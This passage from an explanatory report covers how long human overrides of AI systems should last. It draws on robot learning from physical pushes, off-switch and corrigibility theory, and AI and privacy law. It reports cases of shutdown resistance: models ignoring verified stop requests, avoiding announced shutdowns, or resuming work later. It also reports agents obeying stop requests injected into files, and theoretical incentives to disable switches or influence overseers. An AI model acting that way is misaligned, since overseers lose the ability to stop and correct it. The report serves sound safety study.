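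Even then, ignoring interruptions completely can be a mistake. If the arm shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should not pick up a full cup at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, because the agent has to plan for them without resisting them.

### Evidence: an arm that changes its path

Most robots that people can safely push also go back to what they were doing, though for a simpler reason. Under impedance control, a robot follows a planned path as if a spring and a damper connected it to the path:

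motor effort = *K* × (planned position − actual position) + *B* × (planned speed − actual speed).

*K* is the stiffness of the spring and *B* the strength of the damper. A person can push the arm off its path, but it returns when they let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that this wastes information. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the objective the robot should have had.

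Their arm scores each possible path by its features, such as its speed and its distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the arm plans the path with the best weighted total. When someone pushes, the arm does the following:

1. It bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person had in mind.
2. It adds up the features along both paths.
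3. It updates the weights: new weights = old weights + *α* × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path).
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that.

Suppose distance from the laptop starts with a weight of 0, the planned path scores 2 for distance, and the pushed path scores 5. With *α* at 0.1, the weight rises to 0.3. If the new path scores 4 and the owner again pushes the arm onto a path that scores 5, the weight rises to 0.4. The weight stays there after the owner stops pushing, so letting go of the arm no longer causes a reset.

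Bajcsy and colleagues compared the two designs with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, and in each it began with a wrong objective. It tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with each design. With the learning arm they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the intended one. They also rated both designs on a seven-point scale, where a higher score is better:

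| | Arm that springs back | Arm that learns |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted. | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction. | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me. | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response. | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The study shows that the method works when the push is a correction. The researchers chose the right path and showed it to the participants beforehand, so every participant had a good reason to push and knew where the arm should go. Nobody bumped the arm by accident or changed their mind. An arm that always springs back was bound to do badly in that test.

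The learning arm was also no easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". This is a minor problem when the task involves a cup, but it would matter more for a system that can do damage in its new mode.

### What a single push can mean

An arm that learns from a push can learn the wrong thing. The owner may have had any of these reasons, and the force on the arm would be much the same:

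| Why the owner pushed | What the arm should change |
|---|---|
| Coffee could spill on the laptop. | Keep cups away from laptops. |
| The owner was reaching for the keyboard. | Wait until the owner's hand has gone. |
| The arm was moving too fast. | Slow down, on the same path. |
| The owner bumped into it. | Nothing. |

In the experiment, the arm considered only its speed and the one feature that mattered in that task, so there was little it could get wrong. With more features, a push away from the laptop might also bring the cup lower or closer to the person, and the update would change the weights for height and distance too. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem in a follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, by letting each correction change the weight of only one feature. In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from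 Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) addressed human error with a learning method that they report copes with noisy and unexpected corrections.

Neither remedy determines how widely a system should apply what it learns from an override. An arm that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop might later keep an empty plate away from it too, or might forget what it learned when the next task begins. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when to apply what the arm has learned to new tasks. The drinker at Herrmann's coffee machine could press a button to choose between this cup and all cups. The arm has to guess, and it would often be better for it to ask its owner.

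### The off-switch game

Treating an override as evidence can also justify staying stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a machine whose only goal is to benefit a person, but which is unsure what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or veto it.

Suppose the arm is about to take the short path over the laptop. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the owner is happy with this, in which case the action is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that the owner minds a great deal, in which case it is worth −20.

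| The arm's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| switch itself off | 0 |
| wait for the owner's decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because a rational owner blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the owner is rational, waiting is never worse than the other choices and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a fairly confident machine therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone.

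The original game ends after one decision, but the same reasoning applies after a veto. A rational owner vetoes the action only if it is worth −20, so a veto raises the probability that the action is harmful from 0.4 to 1. Restarting is then worth −20 and staying stopped is worth 0, and waiting five seconds changes neither value. The arm should restart only if it learns something new that bears on the owner's reason, for instance that the laptop is gone or that the owner has said "go ahead".

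Some stops, however, are noise because they carry no information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a machine that lightning switches off. Lightning strikes regardless of whether the machine's action is harmful, so the machine can sensibly continue when the power returns. An arm on a desk can likewise treat a power cut as noise, but it usually can't treat a push that way.

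### When the person may be wrong

People sometimes veto good actions and allow bad ones. Write *U* for the value of the action. Then

expected *U* = P(allow) × (expected *U* after an allow) + P(veto) × (expected *U* after a veto).

Acting at once differs from waiting for approval only in the cases where the person would veto the action. It is therefore better than waiting exactly when the action would still be worth taking, on average, after a veto. So a machine that would gain by restarting after a veto would also have gained by never offering the person a veto.

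Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

| The arm's initial confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Restart after one veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 | −15.7 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 | +0.4 |

An arm that starts out 95% confident would do slightly better by ignoring the owner, because a veto is then more likely to be a mistake than a justified warning. A second veto lowers the value of restarting to −14.3 if the owner's two decisions are independent. They often aren't, because an owner who has misunderstood what the arm is doing will probably make the same mistake twice.

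A machine can be right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the formula depends on the machine's confidence, which may be wrong. MCAS did not use probabilities, but in effect it treated its sensor as always right, so no number of corrections could change its response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person is not fully rational.

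The person may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows which version of the operating system the code is for, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

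| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which code it has, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about the new code and running the old code without asking, since the worst result of running the old code is −1. So even a helpful assistant with a rational user sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch.

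A better solution, if the assistant can communicate, is for it to tell the person which code it has. The person then agrees only in the two good cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the decision alone. But they also found that letting the two exchange only part of what they know can make the assistant defer less. A machine that disagrees with a veto should therefore stay stopped and explain itself as fully as it can. If it restarted, it would be acting on its private information without giving the person a chance to use it.

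*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumptions about the machine. The machine might not value learning, and then the person's decision would be worth nothing to it. Or it might value learning but doubt that a veto reveals what people prefer. The designers can't rely on the arm's uncertainty to keep it switched off unless they also know how it uses new information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it could find out in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. For example, the arm could watch where the owner puts other drinks. This might be informative, but the arm would have taken the decision away from the owner.

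### Command: stopping because a person said so

If a machine obeys only when its calculations favor obeying, the person's control depends on those calculations. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a kind of machine that has no incentive to resist correction at all. They call an agent *corrigible* if it meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
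- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Uncertainty about people's wishes doesn't guarantee any of this. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine built to maximize people's inner satisfaction but uncertain about what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing their displeasure. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The mistake is in its goal, but it is uncertain only about which drug best achieves that goal.

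The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with the arm on the desk. The arm can learn from pushes how far to stay from the laptop and how fast to move. But if the owner doesn't want a robot on the desk at all, the arm has no feature that can represent that, so each push only changes its path slightly.

### Why a stop button is hard to specify

A designer could give the machine one score for doing its task and another for shutting down when someone presses a button, but Soares and colleagues show that the second score is hard to set. Suppose a robot arm gets 10 points for delivering the coffee, its owner presses the button half the time, and the arm loses 1 point if it blocks the button.

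| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The arm blocks the button if the score for stopping is too low. If the score is too high, the arm presses the button itself or, if it can't reach, behaves badly enough that the owner presses it. Only a score equal to the expected value of carrying on removes both incentives. That value changes as the work goes on, so one proposal, called utility indifference, continually adjusts the score to match it.

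A machine that is indifferent to whether its stop button is pressed won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that other systems it builds will stop too. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, for example, it gains nothing from making the machinery obey the button. OpenClaw's "/stop" has a similar gap because it leaves background commands running, though the reasons are ordinary engineering ones.

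The machine may also use the button to avoid losing reward when an outcome is bad. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. But if it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The formula gives the machine the same reward for a shutdown as it would expect if the button stayed unpressed, so the whole plan counts as worth 10.

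Even "shut down" needs a definition. If the arm is holding hot coffee over the laptop when the owner presses the button, cutting its power may make it drop the cup. Freezing the arm leaves the cup above the keyboard, and moving the cup somewhere safe requires the arm to keep acting after the order to stop. Soares and colleagues raise the same question about a machine that is halfway through constructing a building.

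Their model ends once the machine has responded to the button, so it doesn't cover how long the shutdown should last. But an arm that shut down and restarted itself ten seconds later would hardly be tolerating an attempt to turn it off. Read this way, corrigibility implies a lasting stop that only an authorized person can end.

### Later attempts, and what obedience costs

In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no method that met all their conditions for a stop button. Two later papers report progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The method meets most of those conditions, and an extension meets the one about other systems the machine builds. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't need a machine that is already trying to do what the person wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces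 one combined score with a small set of separate scores, and proves that these are enough in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Both results concern mathematical models, so a developer would still have to train a real system to behave like the model.

Other researchers have explained why the problem is difficult. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that any machine that regards its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, does better if people are less likely to override it. Such a machine could make an override less likely without harming anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the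 people who hold the switch. Clark acknowledges that there is dispute over how many systems fit this description.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks such arguments overlook how a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. An AI agent could have similar conditional preferences. A request to stop is also a credible warning that carrying on may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes has two reasons to comply.

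The example is persuasive about how an agent responds when the request is made, but less so about what it does afterward. Many dogs drop the thing and go back for it when their owner looks away. A preference for stopping "when asked" still needs a rule for how long a request remains in force. Without one, an obedient agent could resume a few minutes later.

Obedience can also make a system less useful. Thorstad discusses a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent learns to press a button that gives it three more steps and a second coin, but an agent trained this way sometimes passes it up. Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax and notes that there could be arbitrarily many of them. For the arm, the loss is small if it gives up only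 extra time that its owner has refused, but larger if the owner would have been glad for it to keep working.

### Whose command?

A machine that obeys every order to stop will also obey mistaken and fake ones. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven current AI models respond to requests to stop. They inserted a request at various points in records of agents working on programming tasks, then recorded what the model did next. In the main experiment, the model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

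Without the signature check, they did worse on most tasks. Biyani and colleagues also hid a request to stop in the files and data that a model read during its task, where it should have ignored it. These are the results for one set of tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
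| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models couldn't check who was asking, the ones that stopped most reliably for real requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Being able to check helped Fable 5, which ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of the ones it could verify.

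Models sometimes kept working even when a request to stop carried a valid signature. In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some responses gave the unfinished task as the reason. Others treated the command as evidence about what to do next. When a message announced that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry, replying that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

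Unclear instructions explain some of these failures. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three older models, while solving math problems, avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped avoiding it.

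All of these tests end soon after the request. A model passes if it replies "terminate", and the tests don't check whether it later resumes the task after a context compaction or at the next scheduled run, as some real agents have done.

### Stopping first and learning afterwards

A system can treat an override as both a command and evidence. When the owner pushes the arm, it can stop at once and stay stopped, without first estimating whether the owner is right. While it waits, it can use the push as evidence to work out a path that avoids the laptop, then propose that path to the owner. The arm moves only if the owner agrees. If the system has misinterpreted the push, the owner spends a moment reading a wrong proposal, and the laptop is safe.

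For this to work, the arm's estimate of the task's value must not affect whether it obeys. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds this into a version of the off-switch game. The person sends the machine an instruction about shutting down along with their preferences about the task, and neither may depend on the other. So the new path gives the arm no reason to start moving again, however good it looks.

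The drawback of having the arm ask before it resumes is that the owner has to answer. Someone who pushes the arm aside twenty times a day just to reach the keyboard will soon want it to resume by itself once their hand is gone. The owner could tell the arm so once, and it could then treat those pushes as noise. This is safer than letting the arm infer it, because the owner knows why they pushed.

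## What do laws and developers' rules say about how long a refusal lasts?

Rules written for AI mostly give people a way to stop a system but don't set how long the stop lasts. The rules that do set a period come from consumer and privacy law, and they limit how soon a company may ask again after someone says no. OpenAI's approach instead limits how long an agent has permission to act.

### The AI Act's stop button

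The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Many of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who is a good credit risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page from an online edition of the Act that includes changes up to July 2026, lists what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do. Two of their powers concern refusal:

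- They can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The article sets no duration for either power and doesn't cover restarting. The EU's machinery rules explicitly require that releasing an emergency stop only permit a restart, not cause one.

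Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. It ranks one applicant 40th, but a recruiter reads her application and moves her onto the interview list. Overnight, more applications arrive, and the software ranks everyone again and puts her back in 40th place. The system arguably complies with the first of these powers, because the recruiter can override the new ranking too, but the applicant gets her interview only if the recruiter notices the change.

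Article 14's strictest rule has the same gap. When a system identifies someone remotely, for instance from camera images, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If the reviewers reject a match, the article doesn't stop the system from making the same wrong match again from another camera's images.

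However, a company that relied on this omission would be taking a risk, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, with measures that fit its risks and autonomy. It would be hard to argue that people can effectively oversee a dangerous system if a stop cancels itself after five seconds. The article also lets the provider (the company that supplies the system) specify measures for the organization that uses it, which could include a restart procedure.

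Courts are unlikely to settle the question soon. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Criticism of the oversight rules has often been about a more basic question, whether human oversight works. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an expert named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is looking. Walter adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. The recruiter may therefore be wrong, which is a reason for caution about making every override permanent but a weaker reason for letting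 the software undo the recruiter's decision without telling anyone.

### Who is disengaging from what?

The technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "disengagement of control" to mean that the controller, usually a person, lets go of the controls. This usage can mislead readers who come from aviation. The Lion Air pilots disengaged control in this sense when they released the trim switch, and MCAS could act again five seconds later.

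The definition covers only the letting go and leaves open what the machine does next. The specification deals with the process of disengagement in a separate clause. Its general account of how systems change state is useful here, because it allows for three causes, and a stopped system can start again through any of them:

| Cause of the change | A stopped system that starts again this way |
|---|---|
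| Someone operates a control. | A worker presses the start button on a factory press. |
| The system changes state by itself when defined conditions are met. | MCAS gives a new command. |
| An outside event forces the change. | The power returns, and a heating program starts up. |

ISO/IEC also separates sufficient conditions, which cause a change by themselves, from necessary ones, which only have to hold for the change to be possible. Releasing an emergency stop button is necessary for a restart but never sufficient. With the original MCAS and a stuck sensor, releasing the trim switch and waiting was sufficient for the system to activate again.

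Other parts of the specification would help a designer who wanted stops to last. Each state should last long enough for people to test it and carry out operations in it. By that standard, a five-second pause would be too short if the pilot needs ten seconds to find the cutout switches. Qualified people should also be able to observe each state, for instance in a log, though a log is of little use to a user watching a chat window on a phone.

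The most useful ISO/IEC definition may be that of a safe state, one that does not "have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". By that standard, a pause that leads straight back to the harmful action isn't safe. If a court read Article 14's "safe state" the same way, the AI Act would rule out some automatic restarts after all. But Article 14 doesn't refer to the ISO/IEC definition, so this is only an argument a lawyer could make.

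ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", in which a system is unsafe and cannot listen for feasible instructions or carry them out. An agent that keeps deleting email while the user's messages wait in a queue fits this definition. Under another passage, a system that fails to reach its intended state can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. That is sensible for most changes but fits stopping less well, because the original state before a stop is a running one.

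The proposal for the specification, described on the British standards body's page *Information technology -- Artificial intelligence -- Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, aimed to make interventions easy and brief. It calls for transfers of control that keep interruption to a minimum for "both sides", meaning the person and the AI system. The published introduction keeps this aim but puts "Ideally" in front of it. Minimal interruption suits a warehouse manager who wants to hold back one order, but it suits Yue less well because the purpose of her messages was to interrupt.

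ISO/IEC defines the controller as an authorized human "or another external agent", so one program could stop another and later let it continue. This may be unavoidable when thousands of agents are running at once, but it makes a rule that only an authorized controller may lift a stop weaker than the machinery rules, which require a deliberate human action.

### NIST: find the cause before bringing it back

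The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organizations to be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. Plans for monitoring a system after release should also cover appeals, overrides and recovery.

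The companion playbook, NIST's *Manage*, is more helpful about what comes next. It covers taking a system out of operation "either temporarily or permanently" and recommends roughly this sequence:

1. The organization decides in advance which incidents should lead it to bypass or deactivate a system.
2. When it does so, it records the incident and keeps the material that investigators, regulators or courts may need.
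3. It looks for the root cause.
4. It sets criteria for putting updated components back into use.
5. It retires, but preserves, any component that it can't update to meet them.

This makes the automation's return depend on evidence that someone has dealt with the problem, which a timer can't provide. The mechanics in Jakarta couldn't follow such a process the night before the Lion Air crash because the maintenance log had no record that the captain had used the cutout switches.

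NIST lets each organization set the criteria, so an organization could choose undemanding ones or let the system come back after a day. The process also suits large decisions, such as a company withdrawing a product. A nurse who rejects one recommendation, or a user who tells an agent to leave a folder alone, won't start a root cause analysis, and requiring one would be absurd. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook, so it could add guidance on smaller refusals.

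### Rules that count the months

Privacy and platform laws had to deal with repeated refusals earlier, because companies kept showing people the same request until they gave in.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, "gatekeepers" (very large platform companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) need a person's consent for certain uses of personal data, including combining data from different services. If the person refuses or later withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat the request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year". Read literally, this allows one repeat at any time, even the next day. The Act's introductory recitals suggest a stricter reading, in which the gatekeeper may not prompt the person more than once a year.

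Under California's privacy law, once someone tells a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, the business must wait at least 12 months before asking them to allow it again. If the person tries to use something that depends on selling their data during that time, the business may tell them so and explain how to opt in. The state's regulations make opting back in a two-step process, like restarting a machine after an emergency stop. The person must ask to opt in and then separately confirm.

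The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate people, but it doesn't set a number of days or months for which a refusal lasts. The European Commission may issue guidelines on how the prohibition applies to repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made. The prohibition doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU law on data protection or unfair commercial practices, so it excludes many consent pop-ups.

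In November 2025 the Commission proposed a fixed wait before repeating a refused request to store or read data on someone's device, the kind of request cookie banners usually make. It presented the wait as a way to address people's weariness with these banners. The proposal is separate from the AI amendment that postponed the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Earliest repeat after a refusal on January 1 |
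|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, read literally | January 2, but only once in the year |
| Digital Markets Act, following its recitals | the next January |
| California's privacy law | the next January |
| Digital Services Act | no fixed date |
| EU proposal of November 2025 | July |

All these periods limit repeat requests, but the refusal itself does not expire. After California's 12 months, the business may ask again, but it may not start selling the data unless the person agrees. The equivalent for a machine is a lasting stop, with a limit on how often the machine may prompt the user to switch it back on. MCAS and the truck brake assistant lack this option and either stay off or resume without prompting the operator.

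Under the proposed EU rule, a website that gets a user's consent may not ask again for as long as it can lawfully rely on that consent. If the user refuses, the website must wait six months before asking again. This difference is understandable, since a company has no reason to repeat the question once it has consent. But the rule would lead to repeated requests only for people who keep refusing.

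The limits also apply to each company separately. Someone who regularly visits 50 websites and refuses every time could see 100 requests a year under the proposal, or about two a week. That is far fewer than many Europeans see now, but probably enough that some people would click "accept" to stop them. Because most of these limits cover requests for "the same purpose", a company can ask again sooner for a different purpose.

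A waiting period before asking again would not have helped people whose phones or computers turned an AI feature back on after an update, if the devices did so without asking.

### OpenAI: permission that runs out

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version, since updated, requires an agent to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable (such as money spent) and when it must check with the user. Only the original user or developer can widen this scope, even if the agent is sure that going further would be in the user's interest.

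Every scope must include a "shutdown timer". When OpenAI's timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Usually, a timer ends the human's override instead. The truck assistant's proposed 15-minute timer, for example, would have turned the automation back on if the driver did nothing. Stopping the agent can leave work unfinished, but that is usually easier to put right than unwanted work.

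One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that books a business trip to London. Before starting, it proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. Suppose the user agrees, then writes "stop" after three hours because the meetings may move. The agent has booked the flights but no hotel, and 21 hours remain. Under the passage on scope, the agent's helpers and any third parties it has delegated work to must respect "stop-work requests". The passage doesn't specify whether such a request cancels the scope or only suspends it. If the scope is canceled, the agent needs a new agreement before it books anything else, but if the scope is only suspended, a casual "any news on London?" might be enough to restart the agent.

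OpenAI's rule on conflicting instructions helps to some extent. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority if it contradicts or overrides it, or makes it irrelevant. "Stop" therefore replaces "book everything" and has no expiry date. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean toward treating the earlier conversation as still relevant, taking into account how much time has passed. This helps preserve an old prohibition, such as "don't contact my landlord", but it can also keep an old task active. If the model treats the London trip as still relevant the next morning, it must also take into account that the user stopped it.

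Someone else's instruction can also override a user's refusal. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more authority than the people who use those products. If an airline instructs its chatbot to mention seat upgrades in every reply, and a passenger asks it to stop, the airline's instruction normally takes precedence and the chatbot mentions upgrades again. The model is supposed to consider what the airline would really want, and an airline may not want to irritate a passenger who has said no, but the model isn't guaranteed to interpret the instruction that way.

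A model may lose access to a refusal that is still in force. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. This can have the same effect as the compaction that lost Yue's instruction. The Model Spec partly addresses the problem by recommending that scopes go into a structured record that the platform can check and enforce. The suggested fields include the allowed tools, a deadline and the maximum cost. None is specifically for refusals, though these could go into the free-text details. A refusal recorded this way could still be enforced after the conversation is cut, provided that the software checks the record before each action instead of relying on the model's memory.

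OpenAI also asks agents to plan for being stopped. Before taking a step that can't be undone, an agent should consider what would happen if a crash or a stop-work request interrupted it. It can back up the current state, try the step out first, or write down what it has done and how to reverse it. These precautions would make it easier to repair any damage after a stop. The crews at Nagoya and Amsterdam switched off the automation, but that did not repair the damage it had already done.

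The Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework", describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. In shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, current models, including one of OpenAI's, occasionally carried on after a genuine request to stop. Training a model to follow such a framework is a less dependable way to stop it than a switch.

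### Anthropic: no resistance, and no timetable

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more with whether Claude accepts being stopped than with what happens afterward. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the model. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers unethical, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist a shutdown. This is close to what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility.

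Anthropic's constitution sets no period after which a stopped Claude may resume. Since Claude shouldn't undermine a decision to stop it, the natural reading is that a stop lasts until someone with the authority ends it. That reading is clearest when Anthropic shuts down a model, and less clear when a user tells Claude to stop editing a file, because that is an ordinary instruction that a later one can replace.

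When agents work in teams, it is harder to know whether anyone has lifted a stop. One agent may tell another that the user has approved the rest of the job. Under the constitution, Claude should treat such a message as a report of approval, not as the approval itself, and may need to check it. This matters because a subagent's message can restart an agent without the user seeing it, as in OpenClaw.

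If Claude notices that no human seems to know a process is still running, Anthropic's rules also allow it to bring the work to an orderly close or ask for a person's attention before continuing.

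## How can a designer choose between a pause and a lasting stop?

Laws and developers' rules leave most of this choice to designers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when it may run again. Researchers who study how people work with machines have made more definite proposals, but these conflict.

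### Overrides that always expire

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) wrote in *Intervention User Interfaces* that automation must eventually resume after an override, either after a certain time or when the user explicitly asks for it. The second option allows a lasting stop. Herrmann's later chapter is stricter. Every intervention expires after a certain time or an event, although a person can end it sooner.

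The best example is the truck brake assistant. Schmidt and Herrmann say that accidents regularly happen because drivers forget to switch it back on, though they give no figures. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, with a signal when it comes back on. If a driver presses the button at every highway entrance, where merging cars set off unwanted braking, the system needs reconfiguring. It could use map data to give a clear warning at those entrances instead of braking. People should make the final decision about such a change, with help from the drivers who press the button most.

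A timer suits the truck because the reason for the override soon passes. But suppose a warehouse manager rejects an automatic order for baby food because the authorities are investigating the supplier for contamination. With a timer, the software could place the order again a week later while the investigation is still open. In several of Herrmann's examples, the software instead waits for an event, such as a court ruling or a supplier updating its warranties. An event is a better reset condition here, but the software has to detect it, and an investigation can drag on or end unclearly. Removing the supplier for good might be premature. The manager needs a lasting stop, which Herrmann's scheme doesn't offer.

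Schmidt and Herrmann also want interventions to prevent the "repetition of unsolicited automated behavior", which an override can't do if it expires while its cause remains. They noticed that letting go of a control is ambiguous. Someone in a self-driving car who presses the accelerator and then releases it may want to slow down or to hand the speed back to the automation. They leave open how to tell which. Boeing had in effect answered this question for the trim switch by assuming that a pilot who let go had finished trimming.

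### Automation that defers to people

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer designers fourteen rules of thumb. One, "Defer to People", requires that users can always override an automated system and take full control of it. They give the 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when users can't. Their main reason for the rule is that people remain responsible for the outcome even while the automation is in control, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for something they can't stop.

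The rule is right about the MAX but doesn't mention time, so a designer who asked only whether an override existed could have approved the original software. A more helpful heuristic among the fourteen calls for displays to show the system's current mode and the conditions that will change it. If a display had shown that MCAS would resume five seconds after the pilot released the switch, and the crews had had time to read it, they would have known which system they were fighting.

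Deferring to people is also ambiguous when a person has given two conflicting instructions. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes how the autopilot at Nagoya counteracted the first officer's push on the column as if it were a disturbance. The autopilot was following an outdated human instruction, the accidental go-around. A designer should probably give priority to the latest deliberate action, and the heuristic would be clearer if it included this.

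Jalaeian and colleagues based their heuristics on 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners in two rounds. They call for further testing, so the heuristics are expert advice and not yet findings. A harder objection to deferring to the person is that they may be about to cause an accident. If a driver steers into the path of a faster car, the automation should not simply defer.

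### When a machine may act against its operator

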